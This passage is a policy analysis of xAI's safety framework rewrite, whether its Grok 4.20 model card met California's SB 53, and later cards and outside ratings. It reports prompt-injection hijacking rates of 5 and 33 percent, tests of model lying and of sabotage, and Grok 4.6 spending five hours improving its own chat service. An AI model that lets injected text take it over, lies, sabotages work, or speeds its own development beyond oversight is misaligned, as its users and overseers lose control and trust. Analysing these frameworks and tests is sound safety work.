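xAI kept the limit in the December FAIF, alongside a clause that could excuse a similar release. It is "conceivable", xAI writes, that the expected benefits of some types of release outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identifies. Its example is a model with strong hacking skills that goes only to trusted defenders, which is a long way from a coding model on general sale. Still, the clause would give xAI something to argue if California's Attorney General accused it of breaking its own framework.

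### The rewrite of June 2026

The new FAIF keeps the name and some of the old wording, but xAI rebuilt it around the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU AI Act. xAI cites the code's safety and security chapter as the source of the framework's terms, including "systemic risk", which replaces "catastrophic risk".

| | 30 December 2025 | 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
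| Risk areas | Malicious use; loss of control | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cybersecurity; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
| Full risk assessment | No fixed interval | At least once a year |
| Condition for release | Two limits, with room for benefits to outweigh a benchmark result | xAI must judge the systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin |
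| Numerical limits | 1 in 20 restricted queries; 1 in 2 on MASK | None |
| Named benchmarks | Six | None |
| Security | Protection against a motivated non-state actor | A written goal that also covers insiders and state-sponsored attackers |
| Law | States compliance with SB 53 | Refers to the EU code and "applicable laws" |

Some of the changes are clear improvements. The framework now addresses manipulation and hacking separately. xAI also commits to proceed with a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable, and it has removed the clause about benefits outweighing a benchmark. The yearly assessment is a minimum, and xAI may run smaller evaluations when it updates a model or after a serious incident. It must still evaluate a model before wide release.

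xAI's view of hacking has changed most. In December it described its models as weaker than a human professional. In June it wrote that frontier models working as agents can already give attackers "meaningful uplift", from reconnaissance to the execution of a campaign. This came less than three months after xAI had concluded that Grok 4.20 did not substantially increase cybersecurity risk. The two statements are compatible, because a model can be dangerous without adding much to the danger from its rivals. But a reader of the April card would not have guessed that xAI was about to describe the danger in these terms.

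The main loss is that xAI no longer states any numbers, though it still refers to "risk tiers" and to whether a model has reached a "threshold". Stein-Perlman notes that xAI had already removed some numbers in August 2025, when it left out the example benchmark thresholds from its February draft.

There are reasonable arguments for relying on judgement rather than numerical limits. A developer can train a model to do well on a known benchmark, and a fixed limit on one test leaves out everything else the developer has learned. Under the new FAIF, xAI must also weigh evidence such as expert red-teaming and consider how reliable its tests were. The old limit for loss of control was so weak that careful judgement could easily protect people better.

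Outsiders, however, can't check a judgement as they could check the limit. Grok Code Fast 1 scored 71.9 against a limit of 50, so anyone could see that it had failed. Under the June framework, xAI could publish the same score and declare the risk acceptable, and critics would have no public standard to hold it to. Losing the limit on restricted queries matters more than losing the other limit, because it measured something close to the harm that xAI wanted to prevent and was strict enough to fail a model whose filter let restricted queries through.

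The same weakness makes enforcement harder, because it is easier to prove that a model exceeded a published number than that a company misjudged a risk. Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires* quotes a similar complaint about the EU code from the Future Society, a policy organisation, which objects that developers themselves set the thresholds for unacceptable risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that the updated frameworks of xAI and four other developers "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds".

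The rewrite also fits less well with SB 53's requirement that a framework describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. In December, xAI wrote that it worked with government bodies, private testing firms and academics to identify the critical steps towards a weapon. The June version of that passage leaves out these groups. xAI mentions expert red-teaming and interviews but does not describe a role for outside assessors.

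### The missing justification

Removing both limits is a material change on any ordinary reading, so SB 53 required xAI to publish its reasons within 30 days, or by 30 July 2026 if the change dates from 30 June. The new FAIF contains no reasons. Web searches found no separate justification, though they could miss a short notice on xAI's own site, such as on the *Trust & Safety* page that lists the framework. If xAI gave no justification at all, it breached a separate duty under SB 53, which would not affect the card's own compliance. The searches also found no other edition of the framework from 2026, so the December text almost certainly applied when xAI published the Grok 4.20 card.

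## Whether the card met the law, and how it was received

The Grok 4.20 card supplies most of the information SB 53 requires. The bigger problem is that xAI apparently published it weeks after people had started using the model.

### The required items

The table follows the order of the statute. The first seven items apply to every frontier developer and the last four only to large ones.

| Required item | What the card gives | Supplied? |
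|---|---|---|
| Developer's website | The address of xAI's main site | Yes |
| A way to contact the developer | An email address for inquiries | Yes |
| Release date | Only the date of the card itself | No |
| Supported languages | Five by name, then "several dozen others" | In part |
| Kinds of output | Text, plus images through a separate tool on Grok's site and X | Yes |
| Intended uses | A general-purpose assistant, with examples | Yes |
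| Restrictions on use | xAI's Acceptable Use Policy; no high-risk uses without human oversight | Yes |
| Assessments of catastrophic risk | Summaries of tests on malicious use, loss of control and dual-use capabilities | Mostly; no radiological or nuclear test |
| Results of those assessments | Scores for nearly all the tests | Mostly; no figure for the biology and chemistry filter |
| Extent of third-party involvement | Two tasks for unnamed evaluators, on an early version of the model | In part |
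| Other steps under the framework | Refusal training and input filters | In part |

The card omits the release date, the one item that lets a reader check whether the report came out on time, though anyone can find out roughly when a well-known chatbot launched. SB 53 treats the list of basic facts and the risk summaries separately, so a card that lacks one of the basic facts can still satisfy the paragraph on risk.

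The contact address begins with "media", so xAI presumably set it up for journalists. It probably still meets SB 53's contact requirement, which is only for a mechanism by which a person can communicate with the developer.

xAI lists English, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi and Spanish as supported languages, but its refusal test covers English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. The list is less useful than it looks, because the test doesn't show whether Grok's refusals hold up in Hindi.

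SB 53 requires xAI to disclose the *extent* to which outside evaluators were involved, so xAI did not have to name them. The card describes their two tasks but omits how many evaluators there were, how long they had and what access they got, all of which "extent" would naturally cover. The law also requires a summary of the outside audit's results if the audit formed part of xAI's assessment under its own framework, but not if xAI commissioned it as an extra.

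The last item is the vaguest. A large developer must summarise the "other steps" it took to fulfil its framework for the model, and a framework has to cover much more than testing, including how the developer reviews its safeguards before it decides to deploy. xAI describes its safeguards in the card but does not say who reviewed them or approved the release. The card's text names the FAIF correctly, but the entry in its reference list is "xai risk management framework, 2025", the title of the older policy. The two numerical limits are the same in both documents, so this matters little, but a reader who follows the reference may end up with the wrong one.

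### Whether the card came too late

SB 53 requires a developer to publish the report before or at the time of deployment. Grok 4.20 reportedly opened to subscribers as a beta on 17 February 2026 and reached developers through the API in March. The card is dated 7 April, seven weeks after the beta opened. In it, xAI describes the model as "publicly available through our consumer web and mobile apps" and gives most results for the "final deployed checkpoint", the version in use. Both phrases would also fit a card finished on launch day, so the argument that the card was late depends on the reported release dates.

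If those dates are right, a developer who connected Grok 4.20 to a company's email in March could have looked up the hijacking rate for Grok 4.1, which was 5 percent, but would have had to wait until April for the card that put the new model's rate at 33 percent.

xAI could reply that the beta fell under the exception for development and evaluation, and its internal plans for the beta would be relevant evidence. The argument is weak all the same, since subscribers pay for the service. If the label were enough, a developer could also put off its report for as long as it kept calling the product a beta.

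The reply is even weaker for the API. Developers pay for API access to build a model into their own products, and the statute's definition of deployment includes "combination with other software." So even if the beta was exempt, a report was due in March, and the card came between one and five weeks later. To dispute this, xAI would have to argue that the API release was also a test.

xAI could instead deny that Grok 4.20 was a new or substantially modified frontier model. It could base this on computing power, a question only xAI can settle, or argue that Grok 4.20 was a modest update to Grok 4. SB 53 leaves some room for the second argument, because each large developer must describe in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. But xAI's own account of the model makes it hard to argue that the modification was not substantial. In the card,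 xAI calls Grok 4.20 its "latest model", describes its training from pre-training onwards, and introduces a multi-agent mode. It also credits multimodal training for a score on biology figures that more than doubled.

xAI's best defence against the charge of lateness would be to show that it had published the required information on another page by 17 February, which would make the April card an update. A launch announcement could easily cover the basic list, but a large developer must also summarise its risk assessments and their results, which product announcements rarely do. It is also unclear whether a developer can spread the items over several pages, since the law requires "a transparency report containing all of the following". xAI could hardly argue that it had nothing to report in February, because it writes that it evaluated the model's safety throughout training.

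The act's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not late reports, although a court could consider whether a delay was short or innocent when judging how severe a violation was. California's Attorney General would have to allege that xAI was legally late, and a court would have to decide. On the reported dates, and unless an earlier document exists, the case that xAI was late is stronger than any of the counterarguments, and it is strongest for the API.

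### The cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6

xAI's next two cards came out closer to launch. Grok 4.5 launched on 8 July, reportedly without a card, and received one dated 14 July. The card for Grok 4.6 bears the launch date, 12 August.

| | Grok 4.20 | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from launch to card | 49 days from the reported beta | 6 days | None |
| Cites the FAIF | Yes | No | Yes |
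| Contact address | Yes | No | No |
| List of supported languages | Partial | No | No |
| Outside evaluators of risk | Unnamed; no findings | None mentioned | Unnamed; said to confirm xAI's results on hacking |

The six-day gap for Grok 4.5 is shorter than the one for Grok 4.20 but harder to justify. xAI lists the API, the coding tool Cursor and several commercial gateways among the model's channels, with its consumer apps to follow later. Customers on those channels are plainly using the product. Grok 4.6 also weakens the argument that an update needs no report, because xAI describes it as an extension of Grok 4.5 with longer supplemental training and still published a card on the day of release.

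As xAI published its cards more punctually, their contents moved further from the statute's list. The April card reads like a safety document that opens with a short product description. In July, xAI said the new card's "primary purpose" was to detail the model's capabilities and show where it is most useful. The safety results in that card begin on page 14 of 22, after coding, office work and search.

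The two later cards also omit AgentHarm, AgentDojo and the automated audit, which produced the worst results in the April card. xAI did add an internal test of harmful hacking requests, in which Grok 4.5 complied with 7.8 percent and Grok 4.6 with 6.9 percent, so it still measures some refusals by the model as an agent. Nothing replaces the prompt-injection test, so the cards don't show whether xAI has fixed the hijacking problem. SB 53 allows this because it prescribes no tests, although the California Legislature justified the act by the need for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting".

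Virology is one of the few areas that allow a comparison. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Grok 4.20 scored 54 percent, Grok 4.5 scored 65.5 and Grok 4.6 scored 67.4, against 22 percent for human experts. xAI nevertheless described Grok 4.5's knowledge of dual-use biology and chemistry as "sub-threshold" without naming a threshold. It wrote that Grok 4.6 was below "the FAIF safety thresholds" and that the framework defines them, but the FAIF in force by then contains no numbers and names no benchmarks. Outsiders therefore have no way to check xAI's claim that the knowledge itself is below a threshold. A model that triples the experts' score on a test meant to flag dangerous knowledge may still be safe to release behind good filters, but that is a different claim from the one xAI made.

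xAI revised both cards within a week. The July revision of the Grok 4.5 card corrected a flattering comparison. In CyberGym, a test of whether a model can reproduce known software flaws, the first version put Grok 4.5 at the top with 80.4 percent and gave Anthropic's Opus 4.8 a score of zero, because that model had refused the tasks. In the revision, xAI used Anthropic's own figure of 78.1 percent for Opus and added two models that beat Grok. This matters because xAI's case for Grok 4.20 on hacking had been that it did not exceed the frontier. By the chart of 14 July, Grok 4.5 *was* the frontier, and by the chart of 20 July it was third.

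xAI also changed its description of how it measured knowledge of hazardous biology and chemistry. It first wrote that safeguards were on. In the revised card, it states that it ran the tests in that section without safeguards unless otherwise noted, yet the scores are identical (90.9 and 87.3 percent). One of the two descriptions is probably wrong, and the difference is important because refusals can make test scores understate a model's capabilities. The revision also seems to have introduced an error. Its new scores for a web-search test, 40.7 percent for Opus 4.8 and 38.4 percent for Grok 4.5, are the same scores both models got on an unrelated database test. xAI restored the old figures in the Grok 4.6 card.

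xAI handled corrections better with Grok 4.6. The 17 August version opens with a changelog that lists corrected results for hacking requests, self-harm, MASK and a test labelled "LAB". The changelog doesn't give the old values, so readers need the earlier version to see how much the results changed.

Like the others, Grok 4.3 needed its own report if it was a new or substantially modified frontier model released after SB 53 took effect. xAI uses it as a comparison model in the later cards.

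### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine developers on six aspects of safety. A panel of seven outside experts assigns the grades using evidence the institute collects. xAI fell from fourth place in the winter edition to seventh, and from a D to an F. It scored 0.65 on a scale where a C is worth 2.

The panel's reasons included "gaping holes" that one reviewer found in xAI's risk assessment, such as weak methods for drawing out a model's full abilities and no data on whether its models could speed up AI research. The panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. It also criticised the framework for naming no decision-maker or oversight body, which left the thresholds "effectively non-binding". That is too harsh as a description of the text, since the December FAIF did make its two limits conditions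 of release. But xAI had released Grok Code Fast 1 even though it exceeded one of them, as one would expect when nobody is responsible for enforcing the limit. xAI also did not answer the institute's survey, for the first time since the index began.

The index barely covers the Grok 4.20 card, because its comparison of risk assessments uses the Grok 4.1 card from November 2025. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026, eight weeks after the newer card came out. The institute quotes SB 53's rules on risk summaries beside its criteria for dangerous-capability tests, but judges xAI on a card that came out before those rules took effect. The newer card would have addressed some of the criticism, though not the gap on AI research. It adds a test of manipulation and an automated audit for sabotage and other misbehaviour, and it reports less lying, whereas the institute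 recorded an increase for Grok 4.1.

xAI began to fill that gap in July, though for a different reason. In the Grok 4.5 and 4.6 cards it tests how well its models do the work of its own engineers, and presents high scores as a selling point. xAI also describes how an early version of Grok 4.6 spent five hours speeding up its own chat service. It tried 297 changes and proposed seven, of which three now run in the live product. The panel wanted such data because a model that helps to build its successors could be hard to control. xAI provides the data without discussing that risk.

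xAI's fall in the ranking also had little to do with its cards. It came fifth on risk assessment and safety frameworks, the two areas closest to SB 53. Two Chinese developers, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, finished above it overall although neither has published a safety framework. xAI ranked below them partly because it got an F for current harms, where both got a C-. Reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of children and to "nudify" people in photographs. The overall grade averages six areas, so a C- for current harms would have raised xAI's score by up to about 0.3, bringing it roughly level with the other two. SB 53 does not require a transparency report to mention these images, because the harm, though serious, does not fit the act's definition of catastrophic risk.

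### The challenge to AB 2013

xAI's lawsuit over AB 2013, the California law on disclosing training data, could affect how much the state can demand in future reports. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, is due to hear the case in November 2026. xAI objects that the law forces it to speak and to give away trade secrets. SB 53 is a separate statute, so a win for xAI would not strike it down, but it also orders developers to publish information about their models, and a broad ruling on compelled speech would give them a ready argument against it. The trade-secrets argument would carry less weight, because SB 53 lets developers redact such secrets. The speech argument could carry more, since a company's assessment of how dangerous its own product is lies closer to opinion than a description of its data does. California would answer that the public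 needs the information for its safety, and the California Legislature prepared for this by writing into the act its findings on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. A narrow ruling, for example one that turned only on the value of xAI's data sets, would leave SB 53 much as it is.
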